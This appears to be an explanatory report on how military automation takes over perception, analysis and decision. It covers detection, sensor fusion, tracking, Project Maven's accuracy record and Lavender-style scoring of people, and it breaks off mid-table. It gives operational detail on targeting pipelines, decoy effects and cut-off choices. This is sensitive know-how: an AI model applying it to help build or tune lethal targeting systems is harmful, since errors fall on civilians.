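# Human faculties that military automation can take over: perception, reasoning and decision

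## The human functions at issue and the terms used

Military automation is the use of machines for work that soldiers, sailors and aircrew once did with their eyes, judgement and hands. Radar took over much of the lookout's work in the Second World War, and since the 1970s staffs have used computer models to help them make decisions. Newer systems recognise vehicles in drone video, rank buildings or people as possible targets, draft plans and, in some weapons, determine when to fire. Much of the demand comes from the volume of data. Ukraine uses software to process more than 50,000 raw video feeds from the front each month, according to the retired Australian air marshal John Harvey in *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*.

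Engineers who study how people work with machines define automation by the human function it takes over. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as a device or system independently performing a function that a person formerly carried out. Describing what a machine has taken over therefore requires first describing what the person did.

### Four stages and ten levels

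*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. This is the most widely used division, and military examples exist for each stage.

MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir, works at the first stage, gathering data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and ships' tracking signals. A radar's signal processor works at the second stage, sorting returns into threats and non-threats. Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures for attack, belongs to the third. A "last mile" module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones works at the fourth, guiding a drone to its target after jamming has cut the operator's radio link.

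The stages are not always clearly separate. Harvey treats Gospel as a tool that turns information into knowledge, which would place it in the second stage. This is defensible, since most of its computing goes into sifting footage and intercepts. But its output is a target nomination, a proposal to consider something for attack, which is already a step towards action.

Within a stage, automation comes in degrees. Parasuraman and his co-authors took over a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978:

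1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
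10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because a distracted or doubtful operator who does nothing stops the attack at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

The scale's wording suits choosing and acting better than sensing and analysis, so the 2000 paper describes the early stages in other terms. A display that highlights some radar contacts leaves the rest on the screen, while one that filters contacts removes the rest, so the operator cannot notice if the filter dropped the wrong one. Filtering is therefore a higher level of automation than highlighting, even though the operator has the same authority to decide in both cases.

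A single system can therefore be high on the scale at one stage and at the bottom at the next, because a designer can send the output of each stage either to another machine or to a person. Gospel processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data automatically, but by Israel's account a human operator must approve any destructive action. The last-mile drone is nearly the opposite. A pilot watches the video, recognises the vehicle and selects it, and the machine takes over only for the last part of the flight. The term "semi-autonomous" fits both systems but doesn't show which stages are automated in each.

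Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex plants, agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators in complex systems behave, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. This is a serious objection to using the model to predict, for example, how many errors a crew will make at level 6. It is a much weaker objection to using the model to state which work has moved to the machine, as this report does.

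### Fitts's list

Half a century earlier, the psychologists Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) had compared the abilities of people and machines in eleven statements, as part of their advice on the future of air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part of it, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at five: responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

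Read literally, the Fitts list is a rule for dividing labour that gives each function to whichever side does it better. Critics have attacked that reading for decades. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) summarises the case made by the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. In their view, handing a task to a computer also changes what the remaining people have to be good at, often in ways nobody foresaw. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list works as a theory of why automation happens, which is that machines get the job when they outperform people, but should not be expected to work as a design manual.

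Both points still hold, but the contents of the list have aged. It was published with the caveat that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". One example it gave of human superiority in perception was that people easily recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust. Recognising vehicles under changing conditions is now a standard job for military software, though the software fails in its own ways. The four-stage model dates less quickly because it describes how much of each function the machine does, without requiring a view on whether people or machines do it better.

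### The steps of an attack

The US military divides an attack into six steps, known as the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Sandboxx, *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use this sequence for dynamic targeting, the process for targets that turn up too late for the ordinary planning cycle.

"Fix" covers two tasks. Sandboxx explains it as working out the target's coordinates, while Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), insists that in dynamic targeting this is also the step where forces obtain positive identification. A machine may be good at locating a target but poor at identifying it, or the reverse, so the table below puts identification in its own row. The table also uses plainer names for the steps.

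| Step | Who traditionally did it | The work | Stage in the four-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Lookout, radar operator | Noticing that something is there | Acquiring information |
| Identify (part of "fix") | Imagery analyst, intelligence officer | Judging what or who it is | Analysing information |
| Track | Radar operator | Keeping hold of its position as it moves | Acquiring and analysing |
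| Decide ("target") | Planner, commander | Matching a weapon to the target; approving or refusing the attack | Choosing an action |
| Strike ("engage") | Gunner | Aiming and firing | Carrying out the action |
| Assess | Imagery analyst, intelligence officer | Judging what the strike hit and whether to repeat it | Acquiring and analysing again |

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts an air strike from the Iraq war. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber received a new course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a crater. Roughly four fifths of that hour passed before the aircraft turned, so a faster bomber would have saved very little time. The strike did not kill Saddam, whom American soldiers captured that December. Every step after identification went quickly and well, but none of them could correct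 a doubtful judgement about who was in the building.

The table also separates the human roles more sharply than they were separated in practice. The radar operator who found a contact usually had an opinion about what it was, and a gunner who saw something the commander had not could hold fire. A machine that replaces one of these people takes over the listed function, but it provides the same informal check on other people's judgment only if its designers built that in.

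### Advice, weapons and the loop

The rest of this report refers to two classes of system. A decision-support system is software that analyses or recommends but leaves the decision to use force to a person. Examples are Gospel and the Maven Smart System, the United States military's main platform for combining sensor data, nominating targets and matching them to weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments and the Red Cross use similar definitions, and the report covers the legal disputes over them later, when it discusses the rules.

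Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in whether a person or the machine decides to use force, but both can run the same software. Suppose an image classifier wrongly labels a tractor as a rocket launcher. In a decision-support system, the error appears as a box on an analyst's screen, while in an autonomous missile it sends the warhead into the tractor.

Last-mile drones are a borderline case. If the pilot picks the vehicle and the drone only follows it, a person has selected the target, so the weapon is not autonomous in the sense used here. A drone that loses its link and then chooses among several vehicles by itself becomes an autonomous weapon at that point.

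The other common set of terms describes a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop can stop an action under way but need not approve it beforehand. A human out of the loop can neither approve actions nor stop them. On the ten-level scale, the person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards, unless the system has a working abort control.

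Fitts and colleagues anticipated these arrangements in 1951, when they described four possible roles for future air traffic controllers, from full automation to primary control by people with better data and displays. They least favored automatic control with a human monitor, which is close to what soldiers now call being on the loop. Experiments on long watches had shown that people with little to do grow bored, miss things and sometimes fall asleep, and a monitor who has lost track of the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They concluded that "machines should monitor humans", though the chairman of the committee that sponsored the report noted in his foreword that not everyone would agree. Their finding applies only in part to an officer supervising weapons in a fast engagement, because their evidence concerned dull work and the officer is more likely to have too much to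 attend to than too little.

Another weakness of the loop terms is that they describe only the moment when a person approves or vetoes an action, and leave out everything before it. A commander can be fully in the loop, approving every strike, while choosing from a list that software compiled from data no person has looked at. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion piece by two researchers at the US National Defense University, describes this as a narrowing of the options before human review starts. It sets out five levels of autonomy, and in its account human judgement moves "upstream" as the level rises, from the moment of action to design and authorisation.

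That seems right, but their single scale mixes the stage being automated with the degree of automation. Software that gathers and interprets data is ranked lowest, as merely "assistive", even if it does all of the gathering and interpreting and the human decision-maker has no other information.

### The trouble with the word "AI"

Public argument about these systems mostly uses the term "AI" rather than the stages or levels. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers and policy-makers should drop the term as far as they can and name the system they mean, because criticisms of one system do not carry over to another. Clearview AI's face-matching software, which the company offered to Ukraine, raises concerns about bias and false matches between people who look alike. Primer, another American firm, sells software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted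 audio, translates it and summarises it. The danger there is that a system trained on other speakers may treat a harmless expression in a local dialect as suspicious. Neither objection applies to a program that predicts when an aircraft part will need maintenance.

They see a similar difference between advisory software and autonomous weapons. They argue that target-nominating software lets people offload a morally weighty choice, and that the way a screen presents a recommendation can predispose the reader to accept it. With a narrowly limited autonomous weapon, the concern is mostly whether it works reliably. The contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because whoever launches the weapon also trusts a machine to tell targets apart, only earlier and for a whole class of objects at once.

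Asking about a particular system also leads to answerable questions. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile reportedly uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, and under four hours at 60. They doubt that this is enough footage for a weapon that kills. Their arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is weak, as they partly concede, because carefully chosen stills contain far more variety than consecutive frames of a film. The vehicles, weather and camouflage shown in the frames matter more, as does the missile's error rate on images outside its training data.

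The term "AI" can also leave out weapons that select their own targets. Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, under which AI systems learn from data and improve their own behaviour. The American Shrike missile of the 1960s, which homed on enemy radars, did neither, yet they count it among the weapons that make the final selection of a target. Harvey describes an intermediate case, in which developers use machine learning to work out a weapon's engagement rules and then load those rules as fixed code. The weapon doesn't learn in the field, but no engineer wrote its rules by hand. Classifying it as AI or not will not establish who decided what it fires at.

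The general term "AI" is useful for describing problems that many systems share. Brittleness, the tendency of a trained system to fail on inputs unlike its training data, occurs in most of the systems that Wood and colleagues discuss, so a warning about it doesn't need to list products. Many military systems are also secret, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge some educated guesswork. Describing systems by function is more specific than calling them "AI" and doesn't require a list of products. For example, "This detector finds more of the real tanks in drone video than an imagery analyst does, with no more false alarms" can be tested, unlike "AI makes targeting more accurate", and it leaves open who then decides to fire.

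## Finding, recognising and tracking objects

People are unreliable lookouts when there is seldom anything to notice. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radars, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He simulated the task in a laboratory, where volunteers watched a pointer tick round a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. They detected fewer of these after the first half hour, according to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be more attentive had no effect.

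Psychologists still disagree about the cause. A watch-keeper may lose sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a real echo from clutter, or may adopt a stricter criterion, which means wanting more evidence before reporting an echo. In experiments in the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and steady sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may also stop looking for a while. That produces fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, so in the data it is hard to distinguish from the other two causes combined. Radar-room designers need to know the cause, because a rest break should help a person whose mind has wandered, while a person who can't separate echo from clutter needs a better display.

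People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of search images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Eye-tracking shows that this is partly because searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and they also answer "nothing there" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Training does not remove the effect, which also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. Well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026)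 in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Targets are similarly rare for an analyst looking for missile launchers among ordinary traffic.

### More imagery than analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras than trained people to watch them, and nobody reviewed some footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Adding people to each feed did not solve the problem. In an interview with Jon Bateman, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of *Project Maven* (2026), describes five people staring at drone video all day and still missing a lot (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*).

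Satellites widened the gap between the number of images collected and the number analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. The figure comes from a company that sells images, and armies don't need people to inspect every image of open ocean. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, though, reviewing one company's images would still take about 3,100 people.

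The volume of data keeps growing. The NRO (2026), which runs American spy satellites, has added more than 200 of them in recent years and expects the growth to exceed what human operators can handle. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, expects its data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (Bredenkamp, 2026). Its analysts already use automatic detections to decide what to examine more closely.

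### How an image detector works

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of NGA, described how the agency automates object detection in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. People label objects in images, engineers train a model on them, and the agency runs new images through the model to detect objects, a step called inference.

Labelling means drawing a rectangle round each object and recording what it is. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began this work in 2017, first relied on volunteers from the armed services. The volunteers were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images, Manson told The Wire China. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The expense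 makes sense because the finished model will repeat any mistake the labellers make regularly, such as marking fuel trucks as launchers.

The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers. In training, software runs an image through the network, compares the resulting boxes with the labellers' boxes, and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the early layers respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels or a long tube with its shadow. These patterns are called features. Nobody writes them by hand, and they can include things unrelated to the target. If every tank in the training images stands on sand, the model can come to rely partly on sand to identify a tank.

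The network produces candidate boxes for each new image, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several boxes tend to land on the same vehicle, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Someone also has to choose a threshold, say 0.6, and the screen shows only boxes that score at least that much. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked, on similar images, that boxes scoring 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

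A detector's threshold serves the same purpose as the watch-keeper's criterion, and it doesn't shift after half an hour of watching empty sea. But the operator doesn't see anything that falls below it. A detector also finds only the classes of object labelled in its training data, whereas a human analyst can still notice that a vehicle looks odd without having seen one like it before.

### Why most alarms can be false

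Three numbers describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets. Precision matters most to whoever has to act on an alarm, and it depends on the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the detector examines:

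precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are rocket launchers. Its recall is 90%, so it finds 45 of the launchers. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, so it also flags 199 of the other 9,950 vehicles. Despite these seemingly good rates, only 45 of the 244 flagged vehicles are launchers, a precision of about 18%.

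The next table shows what happens when the threshold or the base rate changes. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Case | Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Recall | False-alarm rate | True nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Stricter threshold | 50 | 70% | 0.2% | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| Same detector, launchers common | 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 180 | 83% |

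The first and third rows describe the same detector. A manufacturer could test it on a range full of launchers, honestly report a precision of 83%, and sell it to an army that will get 18% on an ordinary road network. To reach 90% precision there without losing recall, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, one fortieth of its current rate.

A detector with 18% precision can still be useful. An analyst who checks its 244 detections instead of all 10,000 vehicles has about a fortieth of the work. Launchers also make up 18% of what the analyst sees, instead of 0.5%, so the analyst should miss fewer of them if the laboratory findings on rare targets carry over. These benefits depend on someone checking the detections. Checking can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the five launchers that the detector missed, because they never reach the analyst's screen. To find those,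 someone has to search the original images again.

### Sensors beyond human senses

Ordinary cameras record roughly what a lookout would see from the same place. Other sensors detect things that people can't perceive, or can't perceive at a useful distance.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it adds | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic aperture radar | Echoes of its own pulses, which a computer builds into an image | Images at night and through cloud | Moving objects appear blurred or out of place |
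| Infrared camera | Heat given off by surfaces | Warm engines and bodies in the dark | Little contrast when the ground is as warm as the target |
| Radio receiver | Transmissions from radars, radios and phones | Equipment hidden from view, often at long range | A silent target gives it nothing to detect |
| Acoustic sensor | Sound in air or water | Submarines, or aircraft beyond earshot of any one listener | Wind, waves and background noise |

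Radar can see through cloud, but thick cloud blocks infrared, so an army that relies on infrared cameras still loses coverage in bad weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on Maven, overstates what infrared can do when it says that both can see through cloud.

### Combining sensors

Two imperfect sensors can locate an object better than either can alone. The standard method averages their readings and gives each a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error. Statisticians call the squared error the variance, hence the name inverse-variance weighting. For two readings x₁ and x₂ with errors σ₁ and σ₂:

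combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined error = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a radio receiver places a transmitter 3,100 m along a road, with an error of 100 m, and a drone camera places a truck at 3,000 m, with an error of 50 m. The camera's error is half as large, so its reading gets four times the weight, and the combined position is 3,020 m. The combined error is 1/√(1/10,000 + 1/2,500), or about 45 m, so adding the less accurate receiver reduces the camera's error by only about 5 m.

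The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If the drone and the receiver get their own positions from the same jammed satellite-navigation signal, both may be wrong by 300 m in the same direction, and the software will still report an error of 45 m.

It also assumes that both sensors have found the same object. With errors of 100 m and 50 m, two readings of one truck should typically differ by about 112 m (√(100² + 50²)), so a gap of 100 m is normal, but a gap of 600 m probably means there are two objects. If the software merges the readings anyway, it puts a single truck 120 m from the camera's reading and 480 m from the receiver's, where neither sensor found anything. The display may then look more certain, because it shows one symbol instead of two.

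### From detections to tracks

A detection records one moment, so tracking software follows a moving object by joining detections into a track, in a repeating cycle. If a truck is moving at 15 m a second and a new image arrives every ten seconds, the software predicts that the truck will be 150 m further on and looks for a detection near that point. If it finds one, it averages the prediction with the detection, using the weights described above, and updates its estimate of the truck's speed. This procedure is the Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s. If the software finds no detection, it continues the track by prediction alone for a few cycles, then deletes it if none appears. A detection that fits no existing track starts a provisional one.

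Tracking can also remove false alarms, because a chance error seldom happens three times in a row. If the software confirms a launcher only after three detections in three images, recall in the example falls from 90% to 73% and the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.0008%, which leaves almost no false nominations. But this calculation assumes that the detector's results in each image are independent, and usually they aren't. Maven's software mistook rocks for buildings and trees for people in Afghanistan in 2018, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and a rock that looks like a building in one image will look like one in the next.

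Tracking software can also confuse one object with another. When two trucks pass under the same trees, it may swap their tracks as they come out. One truck is then recorded with the other's history, such as a stop at an ammunition depot. The operator can't see the swap on the screen, because both tracks continue smoothly. Crews under pressure have also misread correct tracks.

### The Maven Smart System

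The Maven Smart System puts all of this on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon approved in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, had won over his superiors with a modest demonstration. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and that the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

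At first Maven supplied only the detections, and soldiers viewed them in whatever video software they already had. Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. That year, Cukor began working with several organisations, including Palantir, on a display for Maven's data, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, began testing it for targeting in 2020. The tests took place in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers and programmers revised the software together in 90-day cycles (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

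After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the system to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest". NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the system become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

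The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The sources can include drone video, radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals, written documents, phone locations and social media posts. Many of the sensors used incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor, the project's founder, has said that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The exact split deserves little weight because it is his impression of the time before his own project, but the complaint is common.

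On the user's map, yellow outlines mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The software also highlights changes, such as a build-up of equipment that may indicate a new base. On live video, the software draws boxes round detected objects, and the user can confirm or reject their labels. After selecting a target, the user can compare the aircraft and weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, then order a strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models, added later, answer typed questions and help with plans.

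Much of the system's value comes from combining data, which would be useful even with mediocre detectors. A corps that once had no easy access to satellite images gains a great deal from seeing them on the same map as its own guns. This helps to explain why the Army kept using the system even though it was plainly worse than a soldier at recognising objects.

### Accuracy in the field

Early reports of Maven's accuracy vary widely. Some of the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In December 2017, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, algorithms analysing video from a small ScanEagle drone correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. A little over a week and several software updates later, accuracy had risen to about 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*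 (2017). In Somalia the same month, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them somewhat, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus's account of Manson's book.

These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the sites differed and the measures probably did too. "Correct 80% of the time" could mean that the software found 80% of the objects or that 80% of its labels were right, and the base-rate example shows how much those two figures can differ.

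The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure dropped to 30% in snow. If these figures are the share of real tanks recognised, they measure recall and don't show how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank. They also don't measure speed or how many images each could process in a day.

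No newer public comparison of the same kind seems to exist, and the figures published since are harder to interpret. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined long after it arrived in Ukraine. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many real targets the area held and how many of them the software found. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms against people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Without one, claims that a machine is better or worse than an analyst are mostly guesswork.

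Official statements do not establish how well Maven performs. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives that Maven has helped with, but the agency is describing its own programme. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency ran inference, and that the delay had improved by 80%. Speed helps when chasing a moving launcher, but a fast detector can still be wrong. MeriTalk reported that NGA has also started an accreditation scheme, its first attempt at common criteria for the accuracy and reliability of such models across defence and intelligence. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when AFP asked how Maven had performed in the 2026 war with Iran.

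The software has also detected people whom human analysts missed or were slow to notice. During a raid in Somalia, it picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, just before a drone strike, an analyst spotted a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it found him in less than a second. These cases show that a detector can be faster and more thorough than a tired person, but they don't show how often this happens, because a team promoting its software has an incentive to remember its successes.

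A correct detection can still end badly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account of civilian harm. The detector made no error in its own task, since there was a vehicle.

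### Weather, terrain and decoys

Maven has been brittle, losing much of its accuracy in unfamiliar places because its early training data came mostly from deserts. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The people looked much the same, so the models must have been relying on the background or on the contrast with it. A human analyst making the same move would also need to adjust, but would still recognise people.

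In Ukraine, snow, unfamiliar tanks, and tanks with their turrets blown off made detection harder. The software couldn't tell these wrecks from working tanks, so it was useless for judging whether a strike had succeeded. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain their models, sometimes overnight. Scores eventually recovered. By the end the team had narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

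The enemy had, in effect, supplied the training data by parking hundreds of vehicles on one road. A military that has no images of its opponent's equipment in the right season and terrain will probably have its worst detectors in the first days of a war, when it most wants speed. Since 2023 the United States has been collecting pictures of Chinese ships to try to avoid this problem in the Pacific. One model has recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, though Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on drone boats that have only one camera.

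People also have to notice when a detector is getting worse. According to Probasco, soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises saw performance decline as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Such a decline is fairly easy to notice in an exercise, because the organisers know where the targets are. Nobody has a list of the enemy tanks that the software misses in a war, so when it detects fewer, its users may not be able to tell whether it is missing more of them or there are fewer to find.

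Decoys exploit a detector that is working normally. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, used an inflatable tank at Fort Liberty as its target, which the teams found with satellite images and algorithms. The organisers counted the detection as a success and weren't testing resistance to decoys, but on a battlefield the same detection could have led an army to waste a missile.

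A stricter threshold gives little protection against decoys, because a good decoy scores as high as a real launcher. Suppose the enemy in the earlier example adds 150 decoys that trigger the detector as often as real launchers do. Precision falls from 18% to 12% with the looser threshold and from 64% to 22% with the stricter one, which wipes out most of the stricter threshold's advantage. A second kind of sensor helps more, since a rubber launcher has no warm engine and sends no radio signals. The enemy can add a heater and a cheap transmitter, but each makes the decoy more expensive and slower to set up. An analyst may still spot the decoy from its surroundings, for example if no wheel tracks lead up to it.

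## Inferring from data who or what is a target

Analysts use intercepted calls, informants' reports, patterns of movement and other indirect evidence to infer things a camera can't show. They may infer that a man asleep at home belongs to an armed group, or that one floor of an office block is a headquarters. Software now does part of this work by scoring people and buildings.

The best-known examples are the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender. Gospel proposes structures to attack, while Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, or of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Israeli analysts previously did this work by hand. Dwoskin (2024) reported in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, for The Washington Post, that they needed at least two independent sources for each entry in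 the "target bank", and that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it.

### How a scoring system works

Engineers begin with records of people whom intelligence officers already believe to be members. They also need features, or measurable facts about each person. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested several in a 2021 book, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He wrote that people choose the features at first and the machine later finds more by itself.

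The software then compares how common each feature is among known members and among everyone else. In the simplest version, each feature multiplies the odds that a person is a member:

new odds = old odds × (share of members with the feature / share of non-members with it)

Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are members, which is close to Israel's estimate for Hamas alone. A resident about whom nothing else is known then has a 1.3% chance of being one. If 60% of members change phones every few months and 10% of other people do, that habit multiplies the odds by six and raises the chance to 7%. If 50% of members but only 2% of others share a chat group with a known militant, that multiplies the odds by another 25, and the chance becomes 66%. (The percentages for the two features are invented.)

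This calculation treats the features as independent. A militant's brother may be in the family chat group and also use one of the militant's old phones, so a single family tie counts twice. War can also change how well a feature separates members from others. If bombing and displacement lead 60% of members and non-members alike to change phones, changing phones no longer indicates membership, and the correct figure for the same person is 25%, but a model trained before the war would still give 66%.

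Some features depend on the output of other software, which is sometimes wrong. The Washington Post reported that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that Unit 8200's language tools couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

A classifier usually learns from examples of both groups it must tell apart, but no army has a verified list of people who are not militants. In February 2023 Unit 8200's head of data science described a tool that avoids this problem with "positive unlabeled learning". Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The software learns to distinguish known members of a militant group from everyone else, including undiscovered members, and engineers can then correct for the undiscovered ones. For example, if analysts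 had found a random quarter of all members, a person with a 20% chance of being on the known list would have an 80% chance of being a member.

The correction fails if the known members are not typical. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., told the magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known examples therefore probably included disproportionately many important members, whose habits may differ. The method can still produce a useful ranking, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in saying that it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But nobody can tell how useful the ranking is without checking a sample against independent evidence.

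### Choosing the cut-off

Someone has to set the minimum score that puts a person on the list of proposed targets. The table below uses invented figures for a population of one million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters.

| Cut-off score | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians wrongly listed | Fighters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 490 | 92% |
| 80 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 2,940 | 80% |
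| 70 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 14,700 | 52% |

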